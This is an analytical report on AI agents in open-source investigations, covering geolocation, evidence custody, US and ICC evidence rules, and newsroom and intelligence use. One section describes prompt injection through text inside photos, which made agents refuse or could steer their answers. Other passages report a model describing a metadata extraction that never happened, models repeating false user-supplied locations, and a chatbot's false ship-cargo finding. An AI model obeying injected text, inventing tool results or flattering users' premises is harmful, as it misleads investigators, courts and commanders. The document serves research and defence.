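Warnings have smaller drawbacks but also help less. Zhang and Wang's warning about location hints improved accuracy only for photos with clear clues. For the other photos, it reduced the share of answers that repeated the hint from 29.4% to 21.0%. It also made answers less precise, with the share that identified a building falling from 27.9% to 24.7%.

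### Text that an agent takes as an instruction

An agent receives both its user's request and the contents of web pages as text, so it may mistake a sentence on a page for a request from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Words inside a photo can have the same effect.

*GEO-Detective* added a visible notice to photos forbidding anyone to geolocate them. The share of photos that o3 declined to locate rose from 33% to 94%, and the share for the agent running on o3 rose from 21% to 84%. The paper counts this as a success because its aim was to protect people's privacy. For an investigator, it would mean that whoever posted a photo could stop the agent from locating it.

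A refusal is easy to notice, but an agent that obeyed an instruction to favour a particular answer could produce a report that looked normal. This test didn't measure how often that happens. A reviewer might discover the manipulation only if the agent had saved each page and image exactly as it received them.

Most tests of agents built for investigations have not included this kind of deception. GeoPAVE and the agents that played the GeoGuessr championship rounds worked with genuine photos, and *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* found that researchers had evaluated agents in this field only under benign conditions. EviScene and AgentFact had to judge false images and posts, but their tests didn't include false pages planted for them to find.

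Researchers can test agents against planted evidence without putting lies on the public web. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes adding misleading documents only to the collection that an agent searches. For open-source investigation, the collection could include forged GPS tags, altered maps and several reposts of one false caption. Running each case with and without the planted material would show how often it turns a correct finding into a wrong one.

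## Preservation, chain of custody and the courts

People who post incriminating or false footage can delete it once investigators take an interest. By the time of any trial, which may be years later, the investigator's saved copy and its custody record may be all that remains. Ordinary software can already do most of the saving. Accounting for what an agent contributed is harder, because lawyers can't cross-examine a language model and the provider may have withdrawn it before the trial.

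### Custody of a single video

Suppose an investigator finds a 40-second video of an airstrike on a social media account. Preserving it in a form a court could use takes six steps.

1. Capture the page and the video file. Archiving software saves the page's source code, comments and appearance, and downloads the video. It is reliable on open pages but often fails on sites that require a login or block automated visits. Recording the screen is a poor substitute. Some cameras and editing programs attach a signed record of a file's origin and edits, and Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, warn that a screen capture breaks the link to it.
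2. Record the address and the time. Software does this reliably. The investigator should keep the time of capture separate from the time shown on the post, which a site may convert to the viewer's time zone.
3. Compute a hash. Software does this reliably too. The widely used SHA-256 method turns any file into a code of 64 characters. The code for the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3.
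4. Store the original unchanged. Some storage systems refuse to alter or delete a file until a set date, which protects it from an agent's mistakes as well as a person's.
5. Work on copies. A program can make the copies, but the record also has to describe each edit. Brightening a frame might make a sign readable and also blur the edge of a shadow.
6. Log each access. Storage systems do this automatically if everyone opens the video through them. They can't log what happens to a copy that somebody has emailed to a colleague.

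An agent can call a program for each of these steps and shouldn't attempt any of them itself. If a language model is asked for a file's hash and doesn't run any code, it can only write 64 plausible characters, much as Copilot described a metadata extraction that never happened. The program should write the hash straight into the record. Deciding what to save and how urgently still takes judgement.

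A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody computed the first hash, but not what happened to the video before that. The Kyiv clip that people shared as footage of Bahrain would have passed every hash check. Someone who alters a stored file can also replace the old hash with a new one, so the first hash should go somewhere the investigator can't edit, such as a timestamping service that signs it with the date. Hashes also don't help find reposts, because platforms recompress videos on upload, which changes the hash.

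Uploading the video to a commercial model gives its provider a copy, which the custody log should record. The upload may also be unlawful or unsafe if the footage identifies victims or witnesses. For this reason, Murtuza (2026) argues in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* that law enforcement agencies can't be allowed to send confidential case data to outside services.

### What an agent adds to the record

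When an agent analyses a video, the custody record has to cover the analysis as well as the video. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) set out what to keep so that someone can later reconstruct an AI system's behaviour. Their position paper is about investigating AI systems that have caused harm, and they haven't tested the procedure on a collection of real cases. But a defence lawyer challenging an agent's finding would need much the same material.

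They rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears. One of the first items to disappear is the context window, which is everything the model receives for one request, including instructions, earlier messages and retrieved text. It is usually lost when the request ends unless software saves it. Logs of requests and tool calls last longer, if someone turned on logging. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are among the most stable items, but the company that made the model usually holds them.

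For the airstrike video, an investigator using a commercial agent could save:

- the exact model version and settings, since a product name such as "ChatGPT" covers many models
- the full instructions, including any standing ones that the organisation has set
- every tool call and what it returned
- every page and image in the form the model received it, each with its own hash
- intermediate outputs, such as notes and rejected locations.

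The instructions matter because they can bias the answer. If the investigator wrote "this is from Bahrain, find the street", the other side should be able to see that, because Zhang and Wang's models often repeated a false location from the user. The rejected locations also matter, because one of them might support the defence.

The software that runs the agent can save all of this automatically, and it should keep the log where the agent can't edit it. It can't record anything the provider withholds, which may include the model's private reasoning and any unannounced switching between models. The version name also comes from the provider, with no independent check. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record tying an output to the version, settings and retrieved material that produced it. They describe this as a missing capability, so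 for now an investigator can write down the version name but usually can't prove it is correct.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

A court might want to see the agent repeat its work, but the results may differ. Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so the same request can lead to a different first search and then to different pages. The web will also have changed since the first run. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add several causes that users may not notice, such as image preprocessing, changed settings, or the provider sending the request to another model or updating the model without announcing it.

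An investigator can reduce the differences by fixing the settings and giving the agent the saved pages instead of the live web. This doesn't help if the provider has withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with o4-mini-high in ChatGPT. That may happen before a war crimes trial begins, since these trials often start years after the events.

Running a model on the investigator's own computer avoids this problem. The popular programs for this can load a model from a single file, which an investigator can hash and store like any other exhibit. Murtuza tested three of them, Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, on Windows and Linux and recovered plain-text histories of prompts and detailed logs of use. The programs created those files as a by-product, and the computer's owner could edit them, so they would support a custody record but not replace one.

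Models that run locally are generally weaker than the best commercial ones, but the gap may be small for a narrow task. In the EviScene test, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a correct verdict with enough evidence slightly more often than GPT-5.5 did.

A failed rerun matters less if the record contains the video frame, the satellite image and the features that match, because a person can then check the location without running any model. If the record contains only the agent's answer, rerunning the agent is almost the only check available. It is a weak check, because an agent that names the same street ten times out of ten may be making the same mistake each time.

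### A 100% custody score

A finding can be wrong even when its link to its source is preserved. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, February 2026) reported 100% adherence to chain of custody for a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to search a phone. GPT-4 worked within a fixed sequence of steps and didn't choose its own tools, so the study didn't test an agent. The material also came from the phone's storage, not public sources.

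The phone was a Samsung Galaxy Note 10 from a forensics competition, with an answer key and a storyline about car theft. Its 13 GB of data included 2,864 databases. The researchers turned the database tables into rows of text and gave each row an identifier. GPT-4 then picked out items such as names, email addresses and search terms, and cleaned them up. A final step linked items, for example an email address to an app.

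| Stage | Total | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Items that GPT-4 extracted | 42 | 40 |
| Records after merging items from the same row | 26 | 24 |
| Links between items | 72 | 68 |

The paper also reports that the system found 100% of the relevant evidence, but the researchers sampled only every sixth row and assumed that the system had missed nothing.

The paper gives no formula for the custody score. The score means that every item kept its identifier and other key metadata. Each identifier consists of part of a hash, the table name and the row number, as in "788492af_messages_42". The hash covers the device ID, the folder and the database name, but not the database's contents.

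Message 42's identifier would stay the same if somebody rewrote the message, but moving an untouched database to another folder would change its identifiers. The identifiers help locate a source but are not evidence that its text is intact. They also don't record who held or copied the data, which is the purpose of a chain of custody. Hashing each row's contents would at least have made changes detectable.

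Traceable items could still be wrong. GPT-4 linked one timestamp to Twitter because the metadata that would have ruled this out was missing. Two of the five links between email addresses and apps were also wrong, including one that connected an address to Twitter although no log supported it. In each case, an investigator could have followed the identifiers to the right rows and found genuine data that didn't support the conclusion. The researchers found these errors by checking the links against the competition's answers, which a real case doesn't have.

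The cleaning step is a risk too, because GPT-4 had instructions to correct inconsistencies. In the paper's worked example, the stored email address begins "heisenbergercarro" and the cleaned one begins "heisenbergcarro", with the highest possible confidence score. This may be a typo, since the paper's spelling is inconsistent, but in a real case dropping those two letters could point to a different person's account. An agent that reads a blurred shop sign or translates a caption makes the same kind of change, so the record should always show the original next to the agent's version.

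### AI as a lead and AI as evidence

Suppose an agent suggests that the airstrike video shows a particular street. An investigator then matches the wall, the sign and the roofline to a satellite image and explains the match in court. The agent supplied only a lead, so the court is judging the investigator's work. The opposing lawyer can question the investigator about each feature.

If nobody can make the match independently and the prosecutor offers the agent's report as proof of the location, that report is the evidence, and its value depends on how reliable the agent is. An investigator can tell which situation applies by asking whether the finding would still be supported without anything the model wrote.

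Many cases will be less clear. An investigator who reads the agent's explanation and finds it convincing hasn't yet independently proved anything. An expert witness may also rely partly on an AI tool. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), an abstract of an article by law professor Jeffrey Bellin, notes that American rules already require experts to show that such tools are reliable.

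Bellin sees a gap in the US rules when the witness isn't an expert. No rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit. For open-source evidence, the equivalent would be an officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the street.

Even when investigators use an AI agent only to find leads, it may discard a video that would have helped the defendant, and the person checking the rest will never see it. The record should therefore list what the agent discarded and why, even if nobody mentions the agent in court.

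### Rule 901 and the question of authenticity

In US federal courts, Rule 901 requires whoever offers an item as evidence to show that it is what they claim. The threshold is low. Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that proposes changes to the federal evidence rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that there must be enough evidence to support a finding that the item is authentic. A judge can therefore admit a video despite having doubts about it, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

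The evidence a prosecutor needs depends on the claim. The capture record and the hash might be enough to show that a certain account posted the video file. To show that the video depicts a strike on a particular hospital, the prosecutor also needs evidence of the place and the event.

Two rules let a written certificate replace a live witness for some of the technical points. In Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva's summary, Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device. A certificate could establish that the court's copy is identical to the captured file. But Furman's committee points out that a certificate of authenticity doesn't make the information reliable, so it couldn't establish that an agent had named the right street.

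One part of Rule 901 does mention accuracy, Rule 901(b)(9), which lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability. It also cites a warning from the committee's reporter that deleting the provision could cause trouble for simple machine-generated evidence, which would presumably include a hash.

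The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes but hasn't proposed adopting it. Someone who claimed that generative AI had fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence to support that claim. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely authentic than not, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets.

This could be hard on social media footage. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the reporter has suggested facts that might support a claim of fabrication, including missing metadata, unexplained compression, gaps in custody and the absence of the original file. Genuine videos from social media often lack metadata and an original file, and platforms compress nearly all of them. A judge might not accept these traits alone as enough to support the claim. Still, an investigator with a complete capture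 record, and ideally the original from the person who filmed it, would be much better placed to answer the challenge.

The draft also covers only fabrication by generative AI. It wouldn't apply to real footage attributed to the wrong city, although McDermott Rees and Koenig see misattribution more often than any other fault.

So far, judges have seen few disputes over deepfakes. Brinsa describes a Federal Judicial Center survey in which 15 of 931 judges reported that someone had challenged a photo, video or recording as a deepfake. The survey couldn't count fakes that nobody questioned. Brinsa also mentions a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment. The fabrication came out in open court only at the informant's sentencing, and nobody has established whether AI produced the recordings.

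Courts may depend more on a file's history if detection gets harder. When the committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026, OpenAI's Shira Anderson said she didn't expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in future. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that Meta also warned of the problem. This was a prediction by two companies, not the committee's conclusion, and other experts sat on the same panel.

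Canadian judges received guidance on the subject the same month (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that the guidance isn't binding and applies existing law. Judges should neither accept a claim of fabrication just because deepfakes exist nor dismiss it without looking at the other evidence. Lee cites an Ontario case, *R. v. Medow*, in which the court rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage.

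### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 707, still a draft, would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

The first version of proposed Rule 707 covered "machine-generated evidence" (National Law Review, *Decoding Proposed Rule 707*, 2025). Most commenters thought the term was too broad, so the committee's redraft refers instead to artificial intelligence, which it defines as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. An agent's estimate of a location would count as the output of such a system, but a hash probably wouldn't.

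Under the revised text, the rule would apply when AI output would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Whoever offered the output would have to establish four things:

- it will help the judge or jury
- it rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Rule 702 already sets these requirements for expert witnesses. The redraft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof. The other side would also have to receive reasonable notice.

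The committee's draft note lists matters a judge would usually consider. These give a fair idea of how a court might treat an agent's geolocation that nobody had independently checked.

| Question for the judge | Likely answer for an agent's geolocation |
|---|---|
| Has anyone validated the process in similar conditions? | Seldom. Most tests used travel photos or Street View, not footage of strikes |
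| Can others reproduce or audit the output? | They can audit it if the log is complete, but may not be able to reproduce it |
| Have independent people evaluated the system? | Yes for many models, much less often for a whole agent with its tools |
| Can the other side get access to the system? | Only while the provider still offers that version |
| Does the other side know how and why it works? | Only in part, because developers usually can't explain a particular answer |

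According to the committee's note, if nobody can explain the process, the court should in most cases find that its reliability hasn't been established. A party could overcome this by having an expert explain how the developer trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. It would be hard to show a low error rate for current agents when they identify exact locations. In Jiang and colleagues' test, GeoPAVE was more than 500 metres off on five out of six street photos.

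On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to put the redraft out for another round of comment. It wanted technology experts to examine the text first and help it decide whether a new rule was needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years, which would be mid-2029 at the earliest.

The rule's supporters and critics disagree about whether AI evidence is already being offered in court without experts. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that it was, especially in criminal cases. But in testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), a witness reported searching case law in January 2026 and finding no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. Both could be right, because the rule would also cover older kinds of AI, such as facial recognition.

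That witness wasn't looking specifically for open-source investigations, and Furman's report doesn't cite a ruling on an AI-assisted one. If an agent only supplied the lead, the judgment might never mention the agent, so even a thorough search of rulings would miss some cases.

### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague has no jury and is more flexible about admitting evidence. Article 69 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, lets judges consider how much an item helps to prove and whether it would make the trial unfair when deciding whether to admit it. The court's rules let judges assess all evidence freely and don't require corroboration to prove a crime. In several trials, the judges have let the parties submit items without ruling on each one, and have assessed relevance and reliability when they wrote the judgment.

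In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, that relied heavily on social media videos of killings. A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime, whereas a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Al-Werfalli died in 2021, so the defence never challenged the videos at trial.

The Rome Statute, adopted in 1998, contains no special test for AI output, so a prosecutor could probably get an agent's report into the record more easily at the ICC than under the proposed US rule. The judges would still have to decide how much weight to give it, and they would have little reason to rely on a report that nobody can check against saved images.

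## Use by newsrooms, rights investigators and intelligence analysts

Journalists and intelligence analysts were using AI on open-source material long before courts began working out how to handle the results. Their accounts show which tasks people will hand over to AI and how mistakes get through. They contain hardly any error rates or measured times, so they are better evidence of how people use these tools than of how well the tools work.

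### Where practitioners find AI useful

In April 2025 Bellingcat founder Eliot Higgins said that using the newest language models to locate and date images was like swapping a hand whisk for an electric one. Willison (2025) quotes him calling it "just the same job done quicker" and adding that the cook has to check the result either way. The comparison suits experienced investigators better than beginners, because spotting a false match between two rooflines takes more practice than checking whether egg whites have stiffened.

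The clearest gains so far come from processing large volumes of material. Malachy Browne, a co-founder of the New York Times visual investigations team, describes the best example in Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*. Early in the war in Gaza, Israel told civilians to flee to parts of the south it had designated as safe. An AI model compared satellite images of the area from before and after the bombing and found more than 500 craters consistent with 2,000-pound bombs. A reporter then checked each one to rule out older craters and water towers that looked like craters.

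Browne's team also worked with a computer vision company to trace the Chinese surveillance balloon that crossed North America, by searching satellite images for its distinctive appearance. In both cases the software looked for one kind of object. Browne says that complex shapes with inconsistent features are harder to detect. Neither project tested an agent that decides what to look for next, so both are weak evidence about whether an agent could run an investigation.

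In *Divining data* (Jordaan, 2025), Zach Seward, who leads the newspaper's work on AI, says reporters can now search large data sets in ways that weren't possible before. Smaller newsrooms may have even more to gain. *AI and the Future of News 2026* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that Elfredah Kevin-Alerechi of the Colonist Report told a conference that AI had let her outlet expand its work despite limited resources. She also warned against giving it "100% trust", which is harder advice for a small outlet to follow because it has fewer people to check AI's output.

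Speed can matter for accuracy as well as for deadlines. In *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes*, a September 2026 feature in Columbia Journalism Review, Higgins says Bellingcat published its findings on the shootings of Alex Pretti and Renee Good as it verified them, instead of waiting 24 hours for a full article, because it expected false statements from the US government. Higgins doesn't credit AI with that work, but an agent that saved even a few hours could be valuable in such a case, provided it didn't introduce false claims.

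AI may also find clues that a person would miss. In The Paper's test, ChatGPT connected a pier in a photo of the Chilean coast with a government decree that few people would have thought to look for. Henk van Ess, who builds verification tools for journalists, told Columbia Journalism Review that the hardest fakes to spot are real photos with one small change, such as a different badge on a soldier's uniform. Van Ess thinks investigators will probably fail if they rely only on detection software or only on traditional detective work. His claim is stronger than Higgins's, because it implies that investigators need software, not just that software makes their work faster.

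Other investigators in the feature describe work that an agent searching the open web couldn't do. Robert Trafford of Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs violent events, says most of its material from Gaza comes through Telegram and other group channels. Forensic Architecture can access some of these only if people there trust it. Imogen Piper of the Washington Post values being able to corroborate information with reporters in the field. Brad Samuels of SITU Research says his firm is working out what security rules it needs for a tool that uses Gemini and for one that runs offline. The offline tool might be the only acceptable choice for footage that sources shared in confidence.

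### What fact-checkers in Germany and Ukraine said in 2025

For the policy paper *From Trust to Truth*, Solopova (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, AI developers and officials in Germany and Ukraine. Ukrainian fact-checkers said that GPT-type models often gave incorrect sources and favoured ones that supported what the user already believed. The research team at RBB, a public broadcaster in Berlin, had seen the models invent page numbers. RBB was also testing geolocation tools, which could identify a city but struggled to give a more exact location.

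Geolocation has clearly improved since then. The other two complaints are less outdated, since Copilot invented a provenance report and newer models readily repeated a false location supplied by a user.

VoxUkraine, a Ukrainian organisation with a large database of propaganda it has fact-checked, tried several times to define a task for an AI agent but found none it was ready to delegate. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle had worked on Digger, a deepfake detector, for at least three years and still couldn't fully use it in daily work. Fact-checkers used reverse image search heavily. Most teams had also looked into using ChatGPT to summarise long reports or find a passage in them, and a reader can check those answers against the document.

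The Paper's test did not find the pattern some had complained of earlier, in which AI handled the easy cases and failed on the hard ones. A model may therefore solve some cases that people find hard, though nobody can reliably predict which. If AI could handle only the easy cases, it would save investigators almost no time, because people already solve those quickly.

The Ukrainian teams were also more worried about what AI missed than about what it flagged. They said that tools were usually right when they marked something as false or generated, but overlooked falsehoods that a person would easily catch. Solopova's interviewees came from a limited group of organisations and gave opinions rather than measurements, but their complaint still matters wherever people review only what the AI has flagged.

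### Whether checking uses up the time saved

German fact-checkers told Solopova that AI could gather and sort material but that people had to make the final judgement. A stricter view is that a person must establish every finding again from the evidence, as the Times reporter did with the craters. This would catch many mistakes, but it might take as long as doing the work without AI.

There appears to be no published trial that timed investigators with and without an agent. Arithmetic can at least show what the answer depends on. Suppose an investigator needs four hours to locate a photo by hand and 20 minutes to check a location that an agent suggests. If the suggestion is wrong, the investigator still has to do the full search. The average time in minutes is then

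average time = 20 + (share of suggestions that are wrong) × 240

The agent saves time if more than one in 12 of its suggestions is right (20/240). If it is right 20% of the time, the average time per photo is 212 minutes, which saves only 28 minutes. If it is right 60% of the time, the average falls to 116 minutes, less than half the original 240.

These figures are invented, and the formula counts each suggestion as either exactly right or useless. A suggestion that is 800 metres off would take longer than 20 minutes to check but could still shorten the search. The formula also assumes that the investigator rejects every wrong suggestion. Accepting one would save four hours but put a false location in the report.

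This division of labour works well for locations because they are much harder to find than to check. That isn't true of an agent's claim to have found the oldest copy of a video online. An investigator can open the copy and confirm its date in a minute, but can't confirm that there is no older one without repeating the search, which would use up most of the time the agent saved.

The craters fall somewhere in between. If each took five minutes to check, 500 would take about 42 hours, roughly a working week, but the reporter wouldn't have had to search all the ground between them. Checking flagged craters can't reveal any the model missed, so the count is best treated as a minimum. That is enough to show that large bombs fell in areas designated as safe, but not that a particular neighbourhood escaped them.

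Translation has a similar limit, since only someone who reads both languages can check it thoroughly. For *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (Ali, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a native Arabic speaker translated 14 interviews with the help of AI and checked the results against the originals. AI saves an organisation with such a person some time, but it is far more useful to one that couldn't otherwise read the material and so has nobody to check the translation.

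Ali and colleagues studied volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a network that delivers food and medical aid during the war. Of 89 survey respondents, 49 said they used generative AI in this work. Through interviews, the researchers found that it was most useful where its output was hardest to verify, because volunteers turned to it when the war made human experts difficult or dangerous to reach. Some volunteers asked colleagues with local knowledge to check the answers.

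Open-source investigators also work remotely because they often can't reach the scene, so they may face the same trade-off, though the survey wasn't representative and its volunteers weren't verifying photos. The volunteers also feared that donors would trust reports less if they were written with AI. Similarly, an editor or court might need extra documentation before believing even an investigator's correct finding, and preparing it would take up some of the time saved too.

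### A false report about a Chinese ship

US intelligence agencies adopted these tools early. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 thousands of analysts were using Osiris, a system the CIA built to summarise open-source material and answer questions about it. The CIA's technology chief, Nand Mulchandani, advised treating generative AI like a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up.

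Others are using public data to watch the US military. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) mentions an Iran-linked user who, according to Anthropic, used Claude to help build software for tracking US naval positions from public sources. A Chinese firm, Jing'an, said it had cross-checked ship and flight data and located more than 100 US warships within days (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). US officials doubted that Chinese firms could get into stealth communications but found their rise concerning. Neither account gives the share of positions that were correct.

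The best-known failure occurred in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. A false intelligence report, produced using AI, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme circulated in the US military. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear weapons components. The analyst didn't notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report. Commanders believed the report and began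 preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.

By then, the analyst's own review and the commanders' reading of the report had both failed as checks. The commanders' reading was unlikely to work because the report looked like any other, and they apparently didn't know that AI had produced its central claim. Readers usually take a polished format as a sign that somebody has done the analysis, but AI had produced the format too.

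Officials caught the error just before the operation because they examined the intelligence behind the report instead of rereading its conclusion. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. It isn't clear that any rule required this check, since CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI output. If the report had shown the relevant manifest entries next to the claim and said that a chatbot had interpreted them, an earlier reader might have caught the mistake before any aircraft took off.

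It also isn't clear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive writes that the chatbot made up its conclusion, but CNN says only that it "inaccurately identified" the material. The chatbot might have invented the components or misread a real entry for ordinary goods. The difference matters because a log could expose an invented source, but correcting a misreading takes someone who understands the cargo.

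This intelligence reporting drew partly on classified material and involved no photo verification. It isn't publicly known whether the chatbot could choose its own searches, so the case can't be counted as a failure by an agent.

### One story in several outlets

The account rests on four anonymous sources. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, didn't immediately reply to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon didn't respond to CNN either. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders have only the sources' word that the report was false.

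Many outlets carried the story, but they were repeating CNN's report and so didn't corroborate it. Some details also changed slightly in the retelling. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the original passage, in which officials discovered that an analyst had used AI. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead credits the discovery to the analyst who had made the mistake.

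The sourcing changed too. CNN attributed the boarding plans to two sources, and the aircraft to one of those two and a third person. The Jerusalem Post attributed the aircraft to "the two other sources", which implied four people instead of three and made the account look better supported than it was. An agent that read only the Jerusalem Post's version would miscount the sources.

Three US senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in the strike on Minab. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish either failure, so the letter is another repetition of press reports. An inspector who obtained the chatbot's log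 could determine what the analyst asked and what the system retrieved.

### Misplaced pictures and missing totals

Chatbots' mistakes about conflict images, such as placing the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv or the Moroccan kitchen in Kharkiv, can spread in a similar way. The false street name and date in ChatGPT's answer about the fire had the same effect as the ship report's format, making it look as if somebody had traced the clip. If a reader posts such an answer or puts it in a briefing, later readers may not know that it came from a chatbot.

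Cases like these are good evidence of how a model's error reaches a decision, but not of how often this happens. If 5,000 analysts each asked a chatbot one question every working day, they would receive 1.25 million answers over a year of 250 working days. One publicly known failure among them could mean that serious errors are extremely rare, or that there are thousands and people seldom notice or disclose them. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources knew of comparable errors before this one, but it gives no number.

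Individual cases also can't show whether AI makes more mistakes than people do. After an explosion at Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City in October 2023, several news organisations cited a statement from Gaza's health ministry that blamed an Israeli strike. Visual investigators then studied the footage, and some of their findings contradicted one another. According to Columbia Journalism Review, several published inaccurate information or reached no conclusion, and amendments and editors' notes followed. Browne has also seen people in major international newsrooms reach wrong conclusions because they didn't fully understand the methods.

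Newsrooms could collect the missing totals themselves by logging every item an agent handled, the minutes people spent checking it, and each error, including those found only after publication. If investigators also verified a random sample of the same items without the agent, newsrooms could measure how much time the agent saved and whether it made more mistakes than the investigators did.
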